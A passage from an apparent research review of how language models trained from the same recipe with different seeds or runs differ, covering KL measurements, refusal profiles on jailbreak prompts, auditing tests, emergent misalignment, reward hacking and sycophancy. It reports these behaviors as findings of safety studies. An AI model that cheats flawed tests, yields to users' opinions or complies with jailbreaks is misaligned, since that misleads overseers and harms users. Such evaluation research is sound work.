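Siblings are therefore about eleven times as far apart as two late checkpoints of one run, but much closer together than two models from the same family. The group estimates that the text itself has an entropy of roughly 0.71 bits per byte, which even a perfect model could not predict. The difference between seeds is about a sixth of that, or about 117 bits over an average text of 972 bytes.

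The sibling pairs were also almost equally far apart, with a mean distance of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.007. These distances show no sign of the two clusters that Juneja and colleagues found among fine-tuned BERT classifiers. But an average over ordinary text would not reveal clusters that differ only in a rare behavior.

Kishino and colleagues excluded two siblings from these figures, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, which were much further from the other seeds than those were from one another. Van der Wal and colleagues had already identified the same two runs as the only outliers among the fifty PolyPythias runs, because their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. The abnormal runs can therefore be identified from KL without any test questions, but they can also be identified from loss, which spiked visibly in both.

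Late in training, from step 120,000 to step 130,000, the squared distance the weights had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but KL grew only as about the 0.2 power of that number. Ten times as many steps therefore raised KL by about 60%. Much of the movement in the weights evidently makes little difference to predictions on ordinary text, which fits the finding that a loss barrier between unaligned siblings mostly reflects how their weights happen to be arranged.

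The rows of the table are only roughly comparable. The seed comparison covers one small model size, while the rounding comparison covers 50 popular models, so the table does not show that rounding a model's weights changes it more than retraining it would. For the Pythia runs, the group also removed the 300 texts on which predictions jumped most between checkpoints. The largest jump was on a meaningless repeated string of symbols. Removing such texts makes sense for studying typical behavior. The group also clipped the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods. Someone looking for rare dispositions would have to reconsider both steps, because they trim the cases where two models might differ extremely.

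### What a small KL guarantees

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts KL into a limit on differences in behavior. The probability of any event, such as a refusal, can differ between two models by at most √(KL/2), with KL in nats. If the KL between two models' replies to a prompt is 0.02 nats, their refusal rates on that prompt differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit holds without a separate test for refusals, and it also applies to flattery, deception and any other behavior that can be identified from the reply alone.

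This is a strong guarantee, but actual siblings are far from meeting its conditions. KL adds up over the tokens of a reply, so a total of 0.02 nats over 100 tokens allows an average of only 0.0002 nats per token. The median difference between seeds that Kishino and colleagues measured converts to about 0.083 nats per byte. At that rate, KL reaches 2 nats after 24 bytes, or four or five words. Beyond that point, the inequality only limits the difference between the two probabilities to at most 1, which is true of any two probabilities. The inequality is more useful when the first token or two will settle a choice.

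Siblings can have a large KL even when their dispositions are the same. If one opens its refusals with "I'm sorry" and the other with "I can't", their next-token probabilities will differ greatly at that point although both refuse. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that models can also be arbitrarily close in KL and still have dissimilar internal representations.

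The most important restriction is that the guarantee applies only to the text used to measure KL, not to kinds of prompts absent from that text. Even within that text, KL can be large at a few positions when the average is low. If the average KL is *K*, it could be as high as *K*/*f* on a fraction *f* of the positions. An average of 0.001 nats, far below anything measured between seeds, would still allow a KL of 100 nats on one position in 100,000.

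### Why the choice of text matters more

In the loss-barrier example, two siblings differed on only one token in 100,000. Suppose one sibling gives a probability of 0.9 to refusing and 0.1 to complying at that token, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence there is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats, a very large difference. Averaged over all the text, it is about 0.000018 nats. The ordinary difference between seeds is more than 4,000 times this average, and even the standard error that Kishino and colleagues report for such a measurement is more than 90 times it.

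Using a different measure barely helps. At the rare token, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.37 nats and the disagreement rate is 100%, but averaging over the text divides both by 100,000, as it does KL. Using text in which every position calls for this decision changes the result by a factor of 100,000, compared with a factor of about five for switching between KL and Jensen-Shannon.

Small samples are also likely to miss such tokens entirely. A set of 4,662 tokens, the number that Fehlauer and colleagues used, has less than a 5% chance of containing even one. Ten thousand texts would probably contain several, but the log-likelihood vector keeps only one total per text. A sibling difference of 0.12 bits per byte implies that these totals typically differ between siblings by about 13 nats in either direction, so the 2.2-nat shift that a rare token causes in one of them would go unnoticed.

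Real models can differ in this concentrated way. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems whose answers a program can check. It measures how far the base model's predictions diverge from each trained model's on solutions the trained model wrote to competition mathematics problems. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another, yet the trained models were much better at mathematics. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote solutions progressively recovered the gain. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its performance to the base level.

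Each of those pairs is a model and its own descendant, and the behavior is a skill rather than a disposition. Fine-tuning on example solutions also produced much more widespread differences, so post-training does not always concentrate differences in a few tokens. Still, the replacement experiments are causal evidence that a few tokens can decide an outcome while the two models agree almost everywhere else. Averaging over all positions would have made the trained and untrained models look more alike than they were.

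Differences cannot cancel in KL as they can in a loss barrier, so researchers can rank individual positions by KL instead of averaging, then read the passages where it is highest. They can also average over selected positions only, as Fehlauer and colleagues did for nouns, verbs and rare words. The same calculation would work for the first few tokens after a dangerous request.

For assistants, the natural material is a set of prompts with replies. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, adapted the whole-text estimate to this case by recording the probability of each reply given its prompt. The result approximates KL averaged over the prompts the researcher chose, and that choice can determine whether fine-tuning appears to improve a model's predictions or worsen them. In their data, fine-tuning one small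 model on a collection called Tulu 3 raised its average log-likelihood by 108 on replies from that collection but lowered it by 34.5 on replies from another instruction collection.

The same method could compare siblings on dangerous requests, with both refusals and compliant answers as the fixed replies. The existing sibling measurements, by Fehlauer and colleagues and by Kishino and colleagues, instead compared pretrained siblings on ordinary text, before any safety training. Their results show that siblings' predictions differ by a measurable and fairly consistent amount, but not how much of that difference would affect what an assistant agrees to do.

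## Do siblings disagree more on unfamiliar prompts?

Siblings usually disagree more on prompts that look quite different from their training data. The size of the increase depends on whether the training data determined the behavior in question, and part of the increase occurs because unfamiliar prompts are harder. Most of the comparisons so far used ordinary text similar to the training data, but many dispositions matter most on unfamiliar prompts.

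### How training leaves behavior open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training recipe underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same held-out performance. The paper compares this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, *x* + *y* = 10 is true when *x* and *y* are both 5, but also when *x* is 9 and *y* is 1. Similarly, two models can predict the training data equally well by different rules, and the difference shows only on inputs where the rules give different answers.

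A model can also fail on new data because it learned a misleading rule that improved its predictions in training. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Its siblings would probably all have learned the same rule and failed in the same way, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem. Agreement between siblings is therefore weak evidence that either one behaves well.

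### Equal test scores, different shortcuts

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the data order and the initial weights of the final layer. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of classifiers chose the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On HANS, a diagnostic set in which word overlap is misleading, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% for sentence pairs with subject and object swapped.

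The siblings did not always differ on unfamiliar sentences. When the first sentence was in the passive voice, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no classifier scored above 4%. Results were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS. The siblings differed mainly where their training had not determined which rule to use.

D'Amour and colleagues extended this to pretraining by training BERT-Large five times and fine-tuning each run 20 times per task. On one task, deciding which noun a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how much each model relied on gender stereotypes, using sentences about people in various professions. Across the models, the correlation between gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Test accuracy barely predicted this reliance (the rank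 correlation was 0.08), while models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other.

A tendency to rely on stereotypes is closer to a disposition than most of what benchmarks measure, and it varied separately from other weaknesses. Across a range of diagnostic tests for MNLI models, a good score on one test was usually a poor predictor of the score on another, so no single unfamiliar test set can replace the others.

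In the same study, fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed disagreed on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, and on about 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. Difficulty matters here because the classifiers averaged only 26% accuracy on ObjectNet, and models that are usually wrong can disagree by giving different wrong answers. The standard deviation of their ObjectNet accuracy was just 0.2 points, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed how often they disagreed.

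### Larger and newer models

BERT classifiers are small and old, and few researchers have repeated such experiments on models that generate text. In one recent example, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took a speech recognition model built on a two-billion-parameter language model and fine-tuned it six times, each with a different seed. All six runs started from the same weights and used 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on similar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

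Difficulty explains some of this. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on clean audiobook recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. The rise from 4.7% to 18.6% suggests that unfamiliarity mattered more than difficulty. The seed's effect on error gaps between demographic groups increased when the training set grew from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings, and shrank when the researchers added 500 hours of more varied recordings. Underspecification would produce this pattern, since more data of the same kind need not resolve what the original data left undetermined. However, the researchers could not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

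*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports an even wider spread among 278 small models trained on synthetic data. The models' final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but after the same fine-tuning, their accuracy on new combinations of familiar items ranged from 7% to 50%.

The spread between runs was less of a concern in much larger models. Madaan and colleagues found that across their ten 7B runs, it was generally well below the 95% confidence interval that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 points and the interval was plus or minus 0.93.

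This comparison makes the siblings look more alike than they are, because the interval extends about two standard errors on each side. The spread between seeds is smaller than one standard error on nine of the 14 benchmark versions and larger on five. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the spread is 0.57 points and the standard error is 0.37. These models were still guessing on MMLU when they had to pick an answer's letter. When the group scored the text of each answer instead, accuracy rose from 26% to 37% and the spread between seeds fell to 0.22 points. One plausible explanation is that the siblings differed in which letters they chose when guessing. Average scores on standard benchmarks reveal little about unfamiliar prompts, so whether siblings disagree more on those prompts remains mostly an open question at 7B.

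### When the differences are only noise

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in test accuracy between seeds has nothing to do with how good the models are. A test set is a sample, and a model can do well on it by luck. To separate luck from real differences, let *ε*ᵢ be the share of training runs that get example *i* wrong. If errors on different examples are independent, the variance of accuracy on *n* examples is

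(1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

Apart from a tiny correction for the size of the test set, variance beyond this amount reflects real differences between runs. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers on one recipe and found that their test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, while the real differences between runs had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half.

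Siblings can still behave differently, because their differences can cancel in the average. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models of five sizes, with ten pretraining seeds per size and five fine-tuning runs per seed. On ordinary MNLI examples, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed 10% to 11% of the time, and two fine-tuning runs from the same pretraining seed disagreed 7% to 9% of the time. Yet the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

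Jordan's formula explains how both can be true. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets example *i* right is 2*ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ). If this happens on a share *D* of the examples, the formula gives a standard deviation in accuracy of √(*D*/(2*n*)). With *D* at 10% and the 9,815 examples in the MNLI set, that is 0.23 points, which matches the measured spread. Each sibling gets hundreds of examples right that the other gets wrong, and the two counts are nearly equal. For a disposition, however, it matters which prompts the siblings disagree on.

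Jordan also found two situations in which the real differences were large. One was unstable training. When BERT-Large was fine-tuned on a small paraphrase task, real differences accounted for 2.08 of the 2.24 points of standard deviation, compared with 0.21 of 0.80 for the smaller BERT-Base. The other was unfamiliar data, which Jordan tested with 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet:

| Test images | Real standard deviation between seeds (points) |
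| --- | --- |
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like pictures | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The spread that McCoy and colleagues found on HANS is also far too large to be noise. The standard deviation was 17 points on the examples with subject and object swapped, while independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points even if there were only 100 such examples. Real differences between runs can also be substantial in language models fine-tuned for a particular purpose. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variance between its training runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions.

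### When disagreement is predictable

A different objection is that disagreement on unfamiliar data may add little to what familiar data already show. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of image classifiers on familiar and shifted test sets. On six of eight shifts, pairs that agreed more often on familiar images also agreed more often on shifted ones, and the relationship was close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches percentages near 0 and 100. The line for accuracy was almost the same, which made it possible to estimate accuracy on the shifted images without knowing the correct answers.

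For images with simulated snow, the line predicts that two classifiers that agree on 90% of ordinary images will agree on about 76% of snowy ones, so disagreement rises from 10% to about 24%. The pattern did not hold for images of cancer tissue or photographs from wildlife cameras, where accuracy on familiar images also predicted accuracy on shifted ones poorly.

This finding doesn't help much in comparing siblings, because the line gives almost the same prediction for every pair. It describes classifiers with a wide range of accuracies and architectures, while siblings have nearly the same accuracy, and each pair agrees at nearly the same rate on familiar data. No one could have used the line to predict which of McCoy and colleagues' classifiers would score 0% on the swapped sentences and which would score 66%.

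There is stronger evidence that some siblings do not disagree much more on unfamiliar inputs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M, two small text-generating models. Runs that started with different random final layers agreed less on unfamiliar data, as the line predicts. Runs that differed only in data order made the same mistakes, so they agreed almost as often on unfamiliar data as on familiar data even though their accuracy fell.

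Ginjala and colleagues' speech models also began from identical weights, yet they differed widely on Common Voice. The strength of the fine-tuning may explain the contrast with the GPT-2 and OPT runs, which used very small learning rates that probably left the models close to their original behavior. Two copies of an assistant that share a base model and differ only in the data order of a light post-training run could therefore be nearly identical even on strange prompts. Assuming the same of siblings with separate pretraining runs would be risky.

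### Choosing the prompts

A fixed set of prompts lets researchers compare results across many pairs of models. It works well when they already know which behavior they care about and can write prompts that elicit it, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of.

Another approach is to run both siblings on a large pool of prompts and keep the ones on which they differ most. The researcher doesn't need to name a behavior in advance, because reading these prompts may reveal one. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with 20 copies of one BERT model, each fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are. They looked for the main pattern in how the copies' ratings differed on sentences about professions. At the extremes of this pattern, the copies disagreed about whether a man could be a nurse or a woman a mechanic.

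Searching for prompts where siblings disagree also turns up many gaps that are due to chance. If a researcher compares a model with itself on 3,000 prompts, drawing 20 replies per prompt for each side, and the model refuses every prompt half the time, at least one prompt will very likely show a gap of 55 points or more. Researchers can draw new replies for the selected prompts to see whether the gap remains. They can also run the same search on two copies of the same run to establish a noise floor.

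Zhong and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for examples on which large models do worse than small ones. They split the runs into two groups, each with half of the large models and half of the small ones, so any difference between the groups had to be due to chance. After allowing for chance, they found that BERT-Large was less accurate than the much smaller BERT-Mini on at least 4% of examples, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher.

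Neither approach helps much if the behavior is so rare that it hardly ever appears in a reply. Output-difference amplification can make it appear sooner. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. To amplify what distinguishes model *B* from model *A*, a researcher generates text from the scores

score of *B* + *a* × (score of *B* − score of *A*)

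where *a* sets the strength. This multiplies each of *B*'s probabilities by the *a*-th power of its ratio to *A*'s, and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose *B* begins a harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000 and *A* does so with probability 1 in 1,000,000, while their other probabilities match. With *a* = 1, the harmful opening appears about once in 100 attempts, and with *a* = 2 about half the time.

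Amplification should work best for branches that split late, since most of their predictions are nearly the same. Siblings from separate pretraining runs differ slightly at almost every token, and amplification magnifies those harmless differences too, which can turn the text into nonsense. Amplification also cannot reveal a behavior that is equally likely in both models. The amplified text comes from neither model, so a researcher must check how likely each model is to produce it.

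### Letting the models write

In the KL measurements in the previous section, both siblings received the same text at every step. When the models write their own replies, an early difference can change everything that follows, because each model continues from its own words. Suppose two siblings have a 1% chance of choosing different tokens at each position, independent of the other positions. The chance that they write the same first 100 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 300 tokens it is about 5%.

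A small difference at the start can therefore decide the whole reply. Suppose one sibling assigns a probability of 0.55 to opening with a refusal and 0.45 to opening with compliance, and the other sibling has these reversed. If the software always picks the most likely token, the first model refuses every time and the second complies. But if a researcher scores both models on the same 100-token refusal, and they assign the same probabilities after the first token, their average log-loss differs by only 0.002 nats per token. Once the text has begun to refuse, both models assign a high probability to it continuing that way.

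Free generation can also make siblings look more different than they are, since two replies can share no sentence and still show the same behavior. Researchers have to classify the replies by behavior, then compare the difference between siblings with the variation among one model's replies.

### Testing for a change in behavior

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a model's behavior has changed, using only its replies. The test is sequential, so the auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

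The auditor sends each prompt to both models and scores each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The auditor then uses a small neural network, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, to bet on which kinds of score come from which model. The stake starts at 1, and each bet multiplies it by a number above or below 1. If the models' scores follow the same distribution, no way of betting makes the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor reports a change if it reaches 20. A stake that grows by a steady 2% per prompt reaches 20 after about 150 prompts.

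The group tried this on versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of comparisons between a model and itself.

With enough prompts, a test that allows no change would flag any two siblings whose scores differ detectably. Richter and colleagues therefore included a tolerance, so the auditor can ignore differences below a chosen size. For siblings, a sensible tolerance would be the difference between same-run copies.

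In its usual form, the test compares the overall distribution of scores. If the score records only whether a model refused, the test will not distinguish two siblings that refuse equally often but on different prompts, however long it runs. An auditor could instead run the test separately for each topic, or repeatedly on a single prompt, but would then need enough replies for every topic or prompt.

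## Do siblings refuse the same requests?

Siblings refuse mostly the same requests, but two pretraining runs on the same data differ far more than two assistants built from a single run. Chang and colleagues found this by comparing refusal profiles across 150 models. They knew of no earlier study that repeated entire pretraining runs, gave every resulting model the same safety training, and checked whether the models failed on the same prompts.

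### Building and testing 150 models

The models are the post-trained DataDecide siblings, which cover 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe and two post-training seeds per run. The group post-trained them using Tülu 3, a public recipe. The models first learned from about 866,000 example conversations, about 111,000 of them concerning safety, and then from pairs of better and worse responses. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

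Most of the results use the 3,212 jailbreak prompts, but the group also tested 1,240 plainly harmful requests and 1,774 harmless ones. All came from public test sets, and the group dropped prompts that overlapped with the post-training data. Each model wrote 20 responses per prompt, for a total of about 9.6 million responses to the jailbreak prompts alone. The WildGuard classifier labeled each response as a refusal or not, and the group left incoherent responses out of the refusal rates.

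A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next, so one response per prompt would have been a poor measure. Chang and colleagues cite Larsen (2026), who found that whether a model refused changed with the sampling seed and temperature on about a quarter of prompts.

The group then calculated the correlation between the refusal profiles of each pair of models. This measures whether two models tend to refuse the same prompts, and it ignores differences in their overall refusal rates. If one model refused every prompt exactly 10 percentage points less often than another, their profiles would still correlate perfectly.

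### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty responses still give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. This noise lowers the correlation between any two profiles, so the group divided it out:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(*ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂)

Here *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the expected correlation between two separate measurements of the same model, each with 20 responses per prompt. To estimate it, the group split a model's responses into odd- and even-numbered halves and correlated the rates from the two halves. Each half has only ten responses per prompt, so they scaled the correlation between halves, *h*, up to 2*h*/(1 + *h*). A correlation of 0.896 between halves thus gives a reliability of 0.945.

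Twelve models built on one data recipe had reliabilities close to 0.945. When both models in a pair have that reliability, the formula divides their raw correlation by 0.945. This raises the mean correlation for same-recipe pairs from 0.767 to about 0.81, and the correlation for same-run copies from 0.930 to about 0.98.

The group also checked the correction by post-training the same twelve models again, with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. The old and new versions had a raw correlation of 0.945 and a corrected correlation of 0.9999, almost exactly what identical models should give. A corrected correlation of 0.98 between same-run copies therefore reflects a small but real effect of the post-training seed.

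### The run matters more than the data

The table gives mean corrected correlations across all 25 data recipes.

| Prompts | Same-run copies | Same-recipe pairs | Cross-recipe pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Plainly harmful requests | 0.990 | 0.890 | 0.861 |
| Harmless requests | 0.987 | 0.867 | 0.844 |
| Jailbreaks, after removing wrapper and request effects | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |

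On jailbreaks, switching to another pretraining run of the same recipe lowered the correlation by 0.173, and switching recipes as well lowered it by only 0.032 more. A model's profile accounts for about 97% of the variance in the profile of a same-run copy, but only about 66% for a sibling from another run. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The most similar same-recipe pair from different runs had a correlation of 0.857, while the least similar same-run copies had a correlation of 0.966.

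The last row of the table covers 1,212 of the jailbreak prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 reusable wrappers. Some wrappers work on almost any model and some requests are easy to refuse, which makes any two profiles look somewhat alike. For each model, the group estimated the effect of every wrapper and every request and subtracted both. The remainder shows how a model reacts to particular combinations. Same-run copies still agreed closely on this remainder, but siblings from different runs agreed much less.

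Most disagreements between siblings were matters of degree. In a typical pair trained with the same recipe, only about seven of 3,211 prompts had one model failing to refuse at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time. On the 10% of prompts that one model most often failed to refuse, a sibling from another run failed only about 7% less often.

Smaller shifts were still enough to change which attack looked most dangerous. The same wrapper worked best on both models in 67% of pairs of same-run copies, but in only 27% of pairs of siblings trained separately with the same recipe. When one wrapper led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other model 2.2% of the time for same-run copies and 25.3% for siblings. A red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) that ranks attacks on one checkpoint therefore can't assume the ranking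 will hold if the developer retrains the model from scratch.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Each seed sets the initialization and the data order, either of which could have caused the gap between runs. To test this, Chang and colleagues reran one of the released 1B runs twice with the same seed and compared all three. After post-training, the three pairs had corrected correlations of 0.839, 0.842 and 0.851, with a mean of 0.844. On the same data recipe, pairs with different seeds averaged 0.814 and same-run copies averaged 0.985, so sharing the seed closed only about 18% of the gap between those two averages.

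Even 18% may be too high. Correlations for the three pairs of released runs with different seeds ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, and one of the reruns correlated at 0.827 and 0.829 with runs with other seeds. The group's intervals for these means reflect uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but not from the choice of pretraining runs. With so few runs, it's unclear whether sharing a seed adds a little similarity or none.

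The group also trained two partial reruns, each with the initialization of one released run and the data order of another. The mean corrected correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initialization, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. These results don't rule out a small effect, because the means changed noticeably when the group left out one base model at a time.

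Copies from the same run are alike because they inherit the same trained network. A developer who keeps the code, data and seed but loses the weights could train another model with nearly the same loss, but it would not reliably refuse the same prompts. It is unclear when during pretraining the refusal pattern becomes fixed. The results of Lu, Tang and Cavallaro suggest that even the last 1% of pretraining can change it, although their branches also differed in data.

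### How often models refuse

The data recipe had a larger effect on how often models refused than on which prompts they refused. Chang and colleagues took each model's mean non-refusal rate and divided the variance among the 150 models into three parts:

| Prompts and classifier | Data recipe | Base model within a recipe | Post-training seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard (corrected for its errors) | 49% | 32% | 19% |
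| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plainly harmful requests, WildGuard | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Harmless requests, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

The 49% in the first row is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%, and whether the recipe or the base model has the larger share depends on the classifier. The result for harmless requests is clearer because the intervals for the two shares do not overlap. How readily these models refused harmless requests depended mainly on the pretraining run, not on the data.

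Comparing datasets by training one model on each can rank them in the wrong order. The group took one model from each of two recipes, checked which one more often failed to refuse, and compared the result with the averages of all six models per recipe. The single models gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons, and still did in 14.8% of those where the recipes' averages differed by at least two percentage points.

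### Identifying a run from its refusals

Refusal profiles were distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took the profile of one post-trained model and looked for the most similar profile among models with the other post-training seed. The closest match came from the same run all 75 times with 3,211 prompts, and 98% of the time on average with 50 randomly chosen prompts. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

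Identifying the data recipe was harder. The group built a reference profile for each recipe from two of its base models, then tried to match models built on the third to these profiles. Even with all the prompts, they matched 24 of 50 (48%) correctly. The expected rate from guessing was 4%, so the data affects the pattern, but less than the run does.

### When the safety training changes

These results apply to models with the same post-training. For one data recipe, the group replaced the 110,800 safety examples with the same number from other public datasets and changed nothing else. Same-run copies then correlated at 0.966 and same-recipe pairs at 0.788, about the same gap as before.

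But when the group compared models across the two sets of safety examples, those from the same pretraining run correlated at only 0.558, far below the 0.811 for siblings with different runs and the same safety training. The group had wrongly predicted that the run would matter more than the safety data. Models that differed in both correlated at 0.470, so sharing a run raised the correlation by only about 0.09.

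The profile also became worse at identifying runs. Using all the prompts, the group still matched all 12 retrained models to the right run, but the average correlation was 0.530 with the right run and 0.501 with the closest wrong one. With 50 prompts, they found the right run only 14% of the time. Attributing a difference in refusals to pretraining therefore requires keeping the safety training fixed.

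### Errors by the classifier

WildGuard incorrectly labels many refusals of jailbreak prompts as compliance. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of responses from the 150 models without seeing WildGuard's labels. After weighting the sample to represent all the responses, they classified about 30% as non-refusals, compared with about 55% for WildGuard. Correcting for these errors lowers the mean non-refusal rate across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

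Such errors could also exaggerate the gap between runs. Same-run copies write very similar responses, so if WildGuard misclassifies one copy's refusal, it will probably misclassify the other's too, which makes the copies look more alike. To check this, the same two researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models, which came from two pretraining runs with two post-training seeds each. Their labels gave a correlation of 0.635 for same-run copies and 0.479 for same-recipe pairs, a gap of 0.156. WildGuard's labels for the same responses gave a gap of 0.203. These correlations are all low because they rest on three responses per prompt and aren't corrected for noise.

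The hand labels make it unlikely that the classifier created the gap, but they leave its size uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. Qwen3Guard, the other classifier, gave a corrected gap of 0.145 across all 25 recipes, compared with WildGuard's 0.173.

### Larger models

All 150 models have 1B parameters and share one architecture and one post-training procedure, which left out the reinforcement learning many developers use. The group also tested smaller models from one data recipe. The gap was 0.204 at 150M, 0.211 at 300M and 0.171 at 1B. These figures are weak evidence that the gap shrinks with size, because the smallest models refused few jailbreaks, which leaves less variation to compare. When the group classified responses by harmfulness instead of refusal, the gap was smaller at 150M than at 1B.

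No one has repeated this experiment with models close to the size of widely used assistants. Two large siblings that refused nearly every harmful request would have fewer chances to differ. But the few harmful requests they did answer might vary from run to run, and those are the ones a safety team most needs to find.

### Harmfulness after ordinary fine-tuning

Research on other dispositions has mostly varied later stages of training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on ordinary instruction data with no safety-related questions. They repeated each combination of model and dataset with five fine-tuning seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

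Some of that range comes from sampling the responses. With 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, sampling alone could spread five tests of one model by up to about 5 percentage points on average, and the observed range was the widest among many settings. The direction of the effect was more consistent, since fine-tuning substantially raised harmfulness in every case. These rates are averages, so they don't show whether the siblings refused the same requests.

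### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested for this effect in 12 open models, with two fine-tuning seeds each. It compared versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code, scoring the alignment of each version's answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10. The scores differed significantly with both seeds in two models, and with only one seed in three others.

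With one seed, insecure code lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by 0.99 more than secure code did, which was not a significant difference. With the other seed, the difference was 2.06, which was significant. An experiment with only one seed could therefore have reached either conclusion about the same model. These results don't prove that the seeds differ from each other, because two similar effects can fall on either side of a significance threshold.

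Some evidence suggests that the starting model influences where the misalignment appears. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterward. If siblings from different pretraining runs have different activations, they might become misaligned on different questions. Testing that would require applying the same narrow fine-tuning to several runs of one recipe, which neither group did.

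Experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task, have the same limitation. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model can pass by cheating. Each condition had four or five reinforcement learning runs to allow for variation between runs. Those repeats can show how much variation comes from the last stage of training, but not how much comes from pretraining.

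### Sycophancy and cognitive biases

The closest parallel to refusal profiles comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. They showed each model a short moral scenario and a verdict they had written in the assistant's name. A user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. For each of 240 scenarios, Huang and Cai measured how much more likely the model was to abandon the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

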